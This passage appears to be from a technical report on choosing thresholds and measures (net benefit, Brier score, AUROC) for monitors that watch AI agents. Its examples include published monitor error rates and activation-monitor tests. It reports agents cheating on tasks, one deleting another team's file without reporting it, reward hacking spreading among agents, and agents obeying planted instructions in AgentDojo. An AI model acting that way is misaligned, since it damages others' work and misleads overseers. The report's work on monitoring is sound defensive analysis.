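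AUROC is also misleading in one of their comparisons. The undistorted model has a higher AUROC than the sensitive test (0.75 against 0.725), but at the threshold needed to detect 95% of cases, the model produces false alarms for about 75% of healthy patients, compared with 50% for the test.

These examples show that the Brier score can choose badly in ordinary situations, but not how often it does, because the researchers looked for cases where they expected it to fail. Net benefit agrees with the doctor each time because its formula includes the doctor's view of how bad each kind of error is. The researchers acknowledge that clinical judgment is "hardwired" into the statistic. They do cite a real study of rules for diagnosing Zika infection, in which a rule with 81% detection and 58% specificity had a much worse Brier score than one with 29% detection and 97% specificity.

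Their conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. They still use the Brier score early in model development, and object only to using it to decide whether doctors should adopt a model or which of two models to choose.

### Which thresholds to average

Flores and colleagues reply that net benefit and the Brier score have the same ingredient, regret. Written with counts instead of rates, regret at threshold *t* is

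*R*(*t*) = *t* × (false alarms / *n*) + (1 − *t*) × (misses / *n*).

Dividing by 1 − *t* gives the misses per case plus the false alarms per case weighted by *t*/(1 − *t*). The base rate π minus the misses per case is the true alarms per case. Subtracting the whole expression from π therefore leaves exactly the formula for net benefit:

Net benefit = π − *R*(*t*) / (1 − *t*).

The narrow monitor's regret at 50%, for example, is 0.0030, so its net benefit is 0.0100 − 0.0030/0.5 = 0.0040, as before.

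At any one threshold, π and 1 − *t* are the same for every monitor, so the monitor that is best by regret is always also best by net benefit. The remaining disagreement is about which thresholds to average over, and Flores and colleagues accept that Assel and colleagues have a point there.

Their solution is to restrict the Brier score to a range from *a* to *b*. Every stated probability below *a* is moved up to *a*, and every one above *b* is moved down to *b*. This loses nothing that matters to operators with thresholds in the range, who would treat a run with a 90% risk the same as one with a risk of *b*. The same adjustment to the outcomes, with 0 becoming *a* and 1 becoming *b*, shows what a perfect forecast would score. The restricted score is

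[mean of (*y* − adjusted *p*)² − mean of (*y* − adjusted *y*)²] / (*b* − *a*).

The proof in their appendix shows that this is twice the average regret over the range.

When the score covers only thresholds from 5% to 20%, a positive result from either of Assel's tests is scored as a 20% risk and a negative one as 5%. Each missed case then adds 0.95² − 0.80² = 0.2625 and each false alarm adds 0.20² − 0.05² = 0.0375, so a miss adds seven times as much as a false alarm. The sensitive test misses 1% of all patients and raises false alarms on 40%, for a score of (0.0026 + 0.0150)/0.15 = 0.12. The specific test misses 10% and raises false alarms on 4%, for a score of 0.18. Lower is better, so the restricted score ranks the sensitive test first, as the doctor does. If the tests report the true frequencies instead of yes or no, the specific test improves to 0.16 but still ranks second.

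Flores and colleagues also tried to reproduce the results for the distorted models, but their figures look unreliable. In their table, the well-calibrated model has a worse Brier score than the one that understates risk, which is impossible if the two rank patients identically. The original figures are enough to compare the distorted models, since the one that overstates risk has the lower regret at all three thresholds Assel and colleagues report.

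The restricted score can also change the verdict on the two invented monitors, but the result depends on the range:

| Thresholds included | Broad monitor | Narrow monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% (the ordinary Brier score) | 0.0092 | 0.0058 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.0124 | 0.0096 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.0079 | 0.0098 |

Lowering the upper limit from 10% to 5% changes the choice from the narrow monitor to the broad one. In the breast-cancer example of Flores and colleagues, guidelines and earlier research put the treatment threshold between 1.66% and 3%, and the ranking of the models stays the same when those limits change moderately. Before relying on a restricted score for any monitor, it would be sensible to check that its ranking is similarly stable.

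Restricting the score to a range of thresholds also weakens the incentive to be accurate outside that range. If the range starts at 5%, a forecaster who believes the risk is 0.1% gets the same score by reporting 4%. Flores and colleagues prove that the restricted score is still proper, because no other report has a better expected score than an honest one, but it is no longer strictly proper. A supplier whose customers might use thresholds outside the range shouldn't rely on the restricted score.

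### Comparing gains at different thresholds

*Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts* (Millard and Flach, 2025) shows why it is misleading to compare the gap between two lines on a decision curve at one threshold with the gap at another. Its example has 100 cases, half of them positive. At a threshold of 10%, model B detects ten more positive cases than model A and raises the same number of false alarms. At a threshold of 90%, model B detects the same number of positive cases as model A and raises ten fewer false alarms.

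In both situations, B avoids ten of the more serious errors, each with a weight of 0.9 on a scale where the weights of the two error types add up to 1. Yet B's lead in net benefit is 0.10 at the first threshold and 0.90 at the second. Net benefit is measured in true alarms, and a true alarm is worth 0.9 at the first threshold but only 0.1 at the second, so the same improvement looks nine times as large at the second. B's lead in Brier loss, which is twice the regret, is 0.18 both times.

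This can reverse a conclusion. The narrow monitor's lead at 50% looks larger than the broad monitor's lead at 1% in net benefit (0.0040 against 0.0030), but it is smaller in Brier loss (0.0040 against 0.0060).

Brier losses are comparable across thresholds only because Millard and Flach hold the sum of the two costs constant. If preventing a harmful run saves a company the same amount at each threshold, and only the cost of acting changes, then net benefit is the comparable measure. The choice makes little difference at low thresholds, because the value of a true alarm on the Brier scale changes by only about 4% between thresholds of 1% and 5%.

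### What recalibration alone would gain

A low decision curve can mean that a monitor ranks cases badly or that its probabilities are wrong, and only the second problem is easy to fix. The second curve described earlier, which shows the best that recalibration could achieve, distinguishes the two problems. Millard and Flach call it the *upper-envelope* curve. At each threshold probability, they keep the costs of the errors fixed, try every cut-off on the monitor's scores, and plot the highest net benefit.

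For the broad monitor with overstated probabilities, the gap between this curve and the ordinary one is 0.0080 at a 1% threshold, zero at 5% and 0.0900 at 50%. The gain at 50% comes from setting the cut-off so high that the monitor flags no runs, so recalibration would stop the monitor from doing harm at that threshold but wouldn't make it useful.

The envelope cannot fall below the two policies without a monitor, because the highest and lowest cut-offs reproduce them. Where the envelope only equals the better of the two, the operator needs a monitor that ranks cases more accurately. The envelope is somewhat optimistic, because its cut-offs are chosen using known outcomes.

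### What the method needs

Net benefit can't be calculated without a judgement of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and test data can't supply that judgement, as *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* points out for medical models. Critics call the result subjective. The standard reply is to show net benefit across the whole plausible range of threshold probabilities, which works well when one model is best throughout. When two models' curves cross within that range, there is no ready summary to pick the winner, as Talluri and Shete (2016) point out in *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve for decision curve analysis*. They propose a weighted area under the curve, with weights from an estimate of how threshold probabilities are distributed, which requires no additional data.

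Net benefit also needs a realistic base rate, which AUROC does not. Suppose a tester compares the two invented monitors on equal numbers of harmful and harmless runs, using a 5% threshold and acting on every flag. The broad monitor has the higher net benefit, at about 0.45 against 0.25 for the narrow one. In real traffic, where 1% of runs are harmful, the narrow monitor is better, at 0.0049 against 0.0038.

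The tester can correct for this by measuring the detection and false-alarm rates on the balanced set and putting the real base rate into the formula. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* calls for a similar correction in medical studies that include only some of the healthy patients. But the correction requires knowing the real base rate, and an error in that rate can change which monitor is the better choice. If 0.1% of runs are harmful instead of 1%, the broad monitor raises about 247 false alarms for each extra catch, up from 24.5. An operator who reviews runs at a 1% threshold would then do better with the narrow monitor.

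Estimates of net benefit are noisy when there are few harmful cases. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) used data on 740 men, 192 of whom had prostate cancer, and repeatedly refitted a model on smaller random samples. At a 15% threshold, the net benefit on the full data was 0.159. In samples with 100 cancers, 90% of the estimates were between 0.144 and 0.180, and in samples with 20 cancers, 90% were between 0.116 and 0.222. Some of that spread comes from refitting the model, which doesn't apply to a finished monitor. But a finished monitor's estimate can still be noisy, because at low thresholds net benefit is mostly the base rate multiplied by the detection rate, and a monitor that catches 15 of 20 harmful runs could have a true detection rate from about 53% to 89%.

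Statistical tests of net benefit can require enormous samples. The made-up biopsy study has 600 patients. Showing a significant advantage over biopsying everyone would take 2,400 to 3,000 patients at a 10% threshold and about 12,000 at 7.5%. At 5%, even 250,000 would probably be too few, and comparing two models could take many millions.

Vickers and colleagues conclude from this that researchers shouldn't require statistical significance. Someone choosing between two buses to the station should take the one that has been on time more often, however small the difference, because waiting for more data means missing the train. They think uncertainty matters for deciding whether to do more research.

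Picking the monitor with the highest estimated net benefit, even when its lead is uncertain, is right when a company has to choose and the options cost about the same. The argument is less convincing if the company could keep its present monitor while it collects more cases, or if it has tried thirty monitors on the same 20 harmful runs. The best scorer of the thirty probably owes part of its lead to luck. The 2008 paper acknowledges that doctors may want more certainty before they abandon an established practice.

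### Decision curves for AI monitors

By 2023, close to 2,000 medical papers a year mentioned decision curve analysis in their abstracts. Machine learning appears to have nothing comparable. In their conference survey, Flores and colleagues looked for net benefit and decision curves as well as more familiar measures, and concluded that evaluation by consequences "remains a niche practice". The survey can't show how many developers of AI monitors use decision curves, but the monitor studies described earlier mostly report AUROC, detection at a fixed false-alarm rate, or the two error rates separately.

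Those error rates are most of the information needed to draw a decision curve. Anthropic's early classifier for Claude Code blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and caught 83% of the overeager ones. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, its net benefit is above zero only when more than about 1 action in 210 is overeager. If a miss is 19 times as bad, that minimum falls to about 1 in 3,900. A company that knew its own base rate could draw the whole curve from figures like these, once it had decided how bad a wrongly blocked action is compared with a missed one.

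## What it costs to escalate, halt or deploy wrongly

Net benefit depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which can be hard to estimate. For example, two careful people at the same company might give figures ten times apart for the cost of a database leak that hasn't happened yet. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. The three invented cases below all use the broad and narrow monitors.

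### Escalating a run to a reviewer

Suppose each review costs $20 of an engineer's time, whether or not the run is harmful, and catching a harmful run saves $2,000 in repairs. The threshold probability is then 20/2,000, or 1%. In 10,000 runs, reviewing everything the broad monitor flags costs $21,600 and saves $180,000, a net gain of $158,400. Reviewing everything the narrow monitor flags costs $1,200 and saves $100,000, a net gain of $98,800.

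The $2,000 is a guess, but it could be badly wrong without changing the choice. The broad monitor requires 1,020 more reviews to catch 40 more harmful runs, which comes to $510 per extra catch. It is therefore the right choice if a catch saves between $510 and about $17,800. Above that, even the runs it doesn't flag are worth reviewing, so the company doesn't need a monitor.

Other errors in the estimate change the threshold even less. For example, if every real alarm also led to a $500 investigation, the threshold would rise only to about 1.3%.

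Mistakenly using the typical loss instead of the average does change the choice of monitor. Suppose nine harmful runs in ten cost $200 and the tenth costs $20,000. The typical loss gives a threshold of 10%, where the narrow monitor is better, but the average loss of $2,180 gives a threshold of 0.9%, where the broad monitor is better. The average is the right figure if the monitor can't tell in advance which harmful runs will be expensive.

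### Halting a run

If stopping a harmless overnight run wastes $500 of computing and staff time, and stopping a harmful one prevents $500 of damage, the two errors cost the same, so the threshold for stopping a run is a 50% chance of harm. Runs flagged by the narrow monitor have an 83% chance of being harmful, compared with 8% for the broad monitor, so only the narrow monitor is useful at that threshold. It remains the better choice if the damage is between $100 and about $12,000.

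Some runs fall outside even that range. Partnership on AI considers the stakes of an agent's actions, their reversibility, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. It classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. If an agent is about to overwrite a live customer database, a wrongful halt might still waste $500 while a miss costs $50,000, which lowers the threshold to 1%. An operator can set a separate threshold for each type of action.

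The value of a halt also depends on what would happen without it. If a reviewer will look at the run within ten minutes, halting it prevents only the damage it would do before then. A slow leak may do very little damage in that time, while a deletion may do all of its damage.

### Deploying a system

Deployment is a single decision about a whole system, so there is no threshold to apply run by run. It depends on the expected missed harm:

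runs × base rate × miss rate × loss per missed run.

Suppose the system will handle a million runs a year, 1% of them harmful, with the same $2,000 loss and $20 review as before.

| | No monitor | Narrow monitor | Broad monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs missed | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed harm | $20 million | $10 million | $2 million |
| Cost of reviews | 0 | $0.12 million | $2.16 million |
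| Total | $20 million | $10.12 million | $4.16 million |

If the release is worth $8 million a year before these costs, the company should go ahead with the broad monitor but not with the narrow one. The company can't decide this from a ranking of monitors alone, even one that puts the right monitor first, because a ranking doesn't show whether the best monitor is good enough to justify the release.

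The formula for expected harm multiplies several uncertain numbers. If the estimates of the base rate, the miss rate and the loss could each be three times too low, the estimate of expected harm could be 27 times too low. The miss rate alone is hard to estimate. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much its monitoring misses on open-ended real traffic.

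Rare catastrophes make this much worse. Suppose one run in 100 million would help someone cause $10 billion of damage, and the broad monitor misses 10% of these runs as well. That adds $10 million a year to the expected harm, which is more than the release is worth. If the frequency is one run in a billion, it adds $1 million, and the release is still worthwhile. No test before release could distinguish these two frequencies, so the sceptics have the stronger argument about deployment.

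Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". The company accepted the many false alarms it expected, since the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. It also made each false alarm less disruptive by passing blocked queries to a less capable model instead of refusing them.

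Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic compares the harm from the two errors but puts no figure on either, so outsiders can't check whether the first version blocked too much or the second blocks too little.

### When reviews are limited

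The $20 review assumed that the company could buy as many reviews as it wanted. If its team can read only a fixed number of runs, the best monitor depends on that number, as it did for the queue of suspicious runs:

| Reviews available | Harmful runs caught, broad monitor | Harmful runs caught, narrow monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 50 |
| 635 | 53 | 53 |
| 1,080 | 90 | 55 |

If the team can review 60 runs, it opens a random 60 of the 1,080 that the broad monitor flags. If it can review 1,080, it opens all 60 that the narrow monitor flags and uses the other 1,020 reviews on randomly chosen unflagged runs, where it finds about five more harmful ones.

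A fixed quota makes it unnecessary to state the costs when choosing a monitor. If the team reviews *K* runs and *H* of them are harmful, the other *K* − *H* are false alarms. With *w* for the odds of the threshold probability, net benefit is

*H*/*n* − *w*(*K* − *H*)/*n* = (1 + *w*)*H*/*n* − *wK*/*n*.

Both monitors have the same *w* and *K*, so the one that finds more harmful runs has the higher net benefit, however bad each kind of error is. Flores and colleagues show that net benefit therefore ranks the monitors the same way as two common measures, precision at *K* (the share of the *K* reviewed runs that are harmful) and recall at *K* (the share of all harmful runs that are among the *K*).

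This works only if every review in the quota is worth doing. Once the team has read the narrow monitor's 60 flagged runs, each further review costs $20 and has a 0.5% chance of saving $2,000, which makes it worth about $10. A team with that monitor should therefore stop at 60 reviews, even if it has time for 1,080.

The company also needs the costs to decide how large the team should be. If it has the broad monitor and can do only 60 reviews, each extra review would cost $20 and save $167 on average, so it should pay for more reviewers before it looks for another monitor.

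These arrangements fall in different cells of Flores and colleagues' table for choosing a measure. Net benefit suits a company that buys $20 reviews as it needs them, and precision or recall at *K* suits a team that can read 60 runs. Flores and colleagues recommend AUROC or the area under the precision-recall curve for a team whose size changes from week to week. The table doesn't cover deployment, because it is about choosing which cases to act on.

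### The error weights for Gemini's probes

Google DeepMind had to weigh these errors when it built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* combines them into one weighted error, which sets each probe's threshold and ranks the methods. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50 and misses a weight of 5. False alarms on harmless security questions that look like attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, have a weight of 2. The published totals fit this formula:

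weighted error = (50 × false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic + 5 × miss rate + 2 × false-alarm rate on hard harmless cases) / 57,

where each rate is an average over the test sets of that kind. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a monitor, has rates of 0.5%, 11.5% and 16.9%, for a weighted error of 2.04%.

When attacks are rare, one miss adds more to the weighted sum than one false alarm, even though the weight on the false alarm rate is ten times the weight on the miss rate. This is because the two rates are shares of groups of very different sizes. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack. Ten million prompts then include 1,000 attacks and 9,999,000 harmless prompts. Each missed attack adds 5/1,000 to the weighted sum, and each false alarm adds 50/9,999,000. One miss therefore counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, which implies a threshold probability of about 0.1%.

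If 1 prompt in 100 were an attack, the same weights would make a miss only about ten times as bad as a false alarm. As long as attacks are rare, the implied threshold is about ten times the base rate. Readers can't tell from the weights alone how bad Google DeepMind considers a missed attack.

The weight of 2 can even do the opposite of what the researchers intended. They accept an occasional false alarm on a hard harmless case. But if such cases are only 1% of harmless prompts, one false alarm on them counts about four times as much as one on ordinary traffic, because their false-alarm rate is calculated separately over a much smaller group. A false alarm on a hard case counts for less only if these cases make up more than about 4% of harmless prompts.

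The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, found that the chosen thresholds led to very high miss rates, and raised the weight to 5. They also tried strict limits on the false-alarm rate but found the sudden jumps in the results confusing. In an earlier automated search for better probes, they used different weights and graded each candidate by its worst weighted error instead of the average.

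An appendix gives the results with the original weight of 1, and the ranking is quite different. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash with a "rolling" probe, which scores short stretches of text and takes the highest score:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rolling probe chosen with misses weighted 5 | Rolling probe chosen with misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary traffic | 0.5% | 0.75% | 0.24% |
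| False alarms, hard harmless cases | 16.9% | 7.6% | 2.0% |
| Misses | 11.5% | 20.6% | 29.9% |
| Weighted error, misses weighted 5 | 2.04% (1st of 16) | 2.74% (7th of 16) | |
| Weighted error, misses weighted 1 | 1.32% (8th of 15) | | 0.87% (1st of 15) |

Flash gives only a verdict, so its error rates are the same under both sets of weights. The probe's threshold can be raised when misses matter less.

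If 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack, lowering the weight from 5 to 1 means treating a miss as 200 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 1,000 times. With the error rates in the table, Flash overtakes the probe at a weight of about 2.3, which treats a miss as 460 times as bad. The choice between the two monitors therefore depends on whether a missed attack is closer to 300 or 700 times as bad as a false alarm, which few people could say with confidence.

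The weighted error also leaves out the cost of running the monitor. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. The lowest error came from using a probe for most prompts and sending the 8% with the least certain probe scores to Flash, although the margins of error were wide.

In this example, researchers with access to real traffic changed a central weight fivefold after seeing its effect, which suggests that people can't easily state these costs in advance. But because the researchers published both sets of results, a reader with a different view of the costs can see which monitor to prefer.

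### The costs that agents assume

When an agent can ask a person for help, its choices about when to escalate imply a cost ratio, even if nobody has given it one. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measures this ratio in eight language models. Each model made a yes-or-no prediction, then either acted on it or handed the decision to a human. The four main tasks were predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films someone would prefer.

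If a wrong action costs *R* times as much as asking a human, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1/*R*. With the $20 review and the $2,000 loss, *R* is 100, so the agent should act alone only when it is at least 99% sure.

The researchers told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for the case in question, and varied that accuracy. They then estimated the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. If we treat that accuracy as the model's threshold, it gives the value of *R* that would justify the model's behaviour:

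| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no finite ratio |

The last two models would escalate more than half the time even if they were certain to be right. The estimates are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to curves that sometimes go up and down. All eight models are well behind today's best, so the wide spread matters more than any single figure. Neither size nor developer predicts where a model falls in that spread, as the two GPT-5 models show.

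The models also misjudged how often they were right, and were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, estimating its accuracy at 80% when it was 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low in some conditions and 27 points too high in others. If an agent is supposed to escalate when its accuracy is below 75% but overestimates that accuracy by ten points, it will escalate only when its true accuracy is below 65%.

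DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. This alone raised the share of correct choices between acting and escalating from 62% to 64% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 65% to 76% for GPT-5-mini. When the models also had more room to reason, the shares rose to 79% and 87%. After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which was not in its training data.

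When the researchers no longer gave the trained model the prediction rule's accuracy, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Its arithmetic was still correct, but at a cost ratio of 4 it made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time. So a model can learn to apply a cost ratio, but someone has to supply the ratio and a reliable probability. The study treats both costs as fixed and known, which it lists as a limitation.

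A company that declines to state how much worse one kind of error is than another therefore leaves the agent to act on a ratio that nobody chose.

### What developers publish

Developers publish some error rates in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and safeguards. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that its safeguards caught 93.5% of key prompts from testers attempting six new tasks related to novel biological threats. OpenAI calls this an early result and is working to improve it, so the figure describes current performance, not a target. A detection rate alone also can't show whether the safeguards are worth their false alarms.

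OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause or end a conversation when the agent appears to be acting outside the user's instructions. The card calls the thresholds "conservative" but gives no number, and warns that the monitor may miss misbehaviour or intervene too late.

The same card does give both error rates for a test by SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. Astra therefore refused 16.7 percentage points more of the harmful requests and 3.7 points more of the harmless ones.

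By these figures, if 1 biology request in 100 is harmful, Astra's behaviour is better for anyone who thinks a miss is more than about 22 times as bad as a needless refusal. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, a miss would have to be more than about 2,200 times as bad. The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble real ones and that a miss is equally bad for both models, although a harmful answer from a more capable model could do more damage.

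When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, counting both true and false alarms. If the rate were exactly 5% and 1 session in 10,000 were truly harmful, there would be at least 499 false alarms for every true one. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable, and accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some harmless uses. The threshold should fall when a more capable model makes a miss worse, but Anthropic gives no figures for the change.

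### Cost ranges instead of single costs

Developers could settle much of this dispute by publishing a range for how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, along with the base rate they assume. Anyone with the monitors' error rates could then check whether the same monitor performs best throughout that range.

Of the two invented monitors, the broad one is better if a miss is as bad as 30 to 800 false alarms, and the narrow one is better if a miss is as bad as 1 to 20. Both ranges are wide, but the choice is the same anywhere within each. For Flash and the rolling probe, the better monitor changes somewhere between 200 and 1,000 false alarms per miss, so more precise estimates of the costs would be useful.

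When the better monitor changes within the range of cost ratios, the company can calculate the cost of each wrong choice. Suppose a false alarm costs $20 and a miss costs either 10 or 100 times as much. If the company acts on every flag, the broad monitor catches 40 more harmful runs per 10,000 than the narrow one but raises 980 more false alarms. If the true ratio is 10, choosing the broad monitor costs $11,600 more than choosing the narrow one. If it is 100, choosing the narrow monitor costs $60,400 more. The company should therefore choose the broad monitor unless it is at least 84% sure that the ratio is 10.

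## Whether scores and thresholds hold up in deployment

Published costs and error rates help an operator only if the monitor makes errors as often in use as it did in testing. Defenders of AUROC worry less about this because they argue that a good ranking is the hard part and that an operator can fit a threshold later. Defenders of scoring rules reply that operators act on the number they see, so a score of 10% has to mean a 10% risk in use as well as in testing.

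An operator that fits a threshold later needs labelled cases from its own traffic, which may contain very few harmful ones. Probabilities that were accurate in a test become wrong when harm becomes rarer or more common.

### When the base rate changes

Testers often use equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. Scores that are calibrated on such a set are too high for real traffic, where harm is rarer. The correction is simple if nothing but the base rate has changed. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is harmful are the odds given by the base rate, multiplied by a factor for the evidence in the case. The evidence factor stays the same, so only the base rate needs replacing:

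new odds = old odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)],

where π₁ is the base rate in the test set and π₂ the base rate in use. On a balanced set, π₁ / (1 − π₁) is 1. A score of 50% means odds of 1, so if 1% of real cases are harmful, the new odds are 1/99 and the probability is 1%. A score of 90% becomes about 8%, and a score of 99% becomes 50%. An operator who halts runs at a 50% risk would therefore have to set the cut-off at 99% on the uncorrected scale.

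Because the correction doesn't change AUROC, a tester who measures only ranking gets no warning that the scores need it.

Base rates can differ widely between AI systems. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheat as agents on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

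Suppose a monitor detects 90% of cheating and raises a false alarm on 10% of honest runs, whichever model it watches. Its AUROC is 0.90 in every row of this table:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Alarms that are right | Runs without an alarm that contain cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 7% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 44% | 1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 67% | 2.5% |
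| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 94% | 16% |

Someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should act when the risk reaches 10%. For Astra, the risk stays below 10% even when a run sets off an alarm, so alarms aren't worth acting on. Gemini 3.8 Flash runs exceed that threshold even without an alarm, so the operator should review every run. The monitor is useful only for the two models in between.

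Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to test for cheating, so the rates in ordinary use may be quite different. A real monitor would also detect cheating more easily in some models than in others.

The base rate can also vary within a single deployment. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran networks of 256 agents that could see their neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Scores corrected with the average base rate for the whole network would be too low for agents with a cheating neighbour and too high for the rest. A better monitor would also use a neighbour's cheating as evidence.

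### Thresholds fixed before the test

If only the base rate changes, a threshold that gives a 5% false alarm rate in the test will still give 5% in use. Gao tested whether this holds for activation monitors by fixing their thresholds on one set of cases and measuring their errors on another. Gao chose the thresholds to keep the false alarm rate below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence.

Gao used four settings. The first was the set of high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues, and the second was predicting whether a small Llama model would refuse a request. The third was AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent finds planted instructions while using its tools and the monitor predicts whether the agent will follow them. The fourth was ST-WebAgentBench, in which the monitor predicts whether an agent working in a web browser will fail its task.

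| Setting and monitor | AUROC | Detection / false alarms, 5% limit | Detection / false alarms, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations, activations and text | 0.957 | 64% / 0.7% | 74% / 2.3% |
| Refusals, activations and text | 0.935 | 72% / 2.4% | 78% / 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, last token's activations | 0.803 | 5% / 0% | 53% / 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, average activations | 0.922 | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% |
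| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao required at least 80% detection at both false-alarm limits, and no monitor reached it. Gao calls this standard a convention, and the results for high-stakes conversations are better than they look. The monitor detected 64% of them while raising false alarms on only 0.7% of harmless conversations, far below the 5% limit. Gao had to set the threshold very cautiously because there were only 69 harmless examples to set it with. With more examples, Gao could probably have lowered the threshold and detected more high-stakes conversations using the same ranking.

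Adding activations to a monitor that used only the visible text also helped in the first two settings. Detection at the 5% limit rose from 38% to 64% for high-stakes conversations and from 61% to 72% for refusals. When Gao retrained the refusal monitor for low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell while its detection rose. Gao concludes only that a high AUROC doesn't show that an activation monitor's alarms will work, not that such monitors fail in general.

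The AgentDojo results are more worrying. Gao ran each case ten times, and in 38 cases the agent obeyed the planted instructions at least once. The monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 at the 5% limit. Most attempts where the agent obeyed scored higher than most where it didn't, but a few harmless attempts in the calibration data had very high scores, and the threshold had to be above nearly all of them.

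The contrast makes AUROC look somewhat worse than it should, because Gao calculated the 0.92 over single attempts and the detection rate over whole cases. The sample is also small, with 38 cases rather than the planned minimum of 40. Catching none of them is consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 9%.

The monitor that read only the last token's activations had a different problem, too many false alarms. Its AUROC was 0.80, and its threshold was meant to keep false alarms below 10%, but it raised them on 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. Gao had set the threshold at the fifth-highest score among 100 harmless calibration cases, so about 5% of new harmless cases should have exceeded it. If the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 1 in 570. The test cases therefore almost certainly differed in some way that affected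 the monitor's scores, even though they came from the same benchmark and agent.

An overall false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between kinds of work. At the 5% limit, a text-based monitor raised false alarms on 2.7% of all AgentDojo cases but on 14% of those in a simulated Slack workspace. There were only two false alarms, both in Slack, but the higher rate would matter to a team that worked mainly in Slack.

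### Steps, runs and the number of examples

A threshold can also fail because the tester counts false alarms per step and the operator counts them per run. A small false-alarm rate per step adds up over a long run, such as a Claude Code run with many tool calls. At 5% per step, the chance of no alarm in ten independent steps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of harmless ten-step runs set off at least one alarm.

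Errors in real runs are rarely independent. Suppose the monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of steps and each run has ten steps. If the same odd file name triggers the monitor at every step, the alarms fall in the same runs, and the rate per run could be as low as 5%. If no run has more than one alarm, the rate per run is 50%. No amount of step-level data can distinguish these cases unless it records which run each step belongs to. Gao avoids this problem by taking the highest score from each harmless task and setting the threshold on those scores.

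Certifying with 95% confidence that a threshold gives false alarms on at most 5% of harmless cases takes at least 59 independent harmless examples. The lowest threshold that raises no alarm on any of the examples is their highest score. This threshold exceeds the 5% limit only if every example scored below the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. The chance of that is 0.95 for one example and 0.95ⁿ for *n* independent ones, which is 5.1% for 58 examples and 4.9% for 59.

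The same calculation gives 29 examples for a 10% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. Gao had only 23 examples in the ST-WebAgentBench setting, too few to certify any limit below about 12%. The monitor therefore had no usable threshold and never raised an alarm. Gao rightly doesn't count the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

Harmless runs are usually plentiful, so finding 299 shouldn't be hard. But they must be independent, and 299 steps from a few runs aren't. Harmless runs can also be used to certify only the false-alarm rate. Estimating how much harm the monitor detects requires harmful examples, which are much scarcer.

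### Calibration across different kinds of traffic

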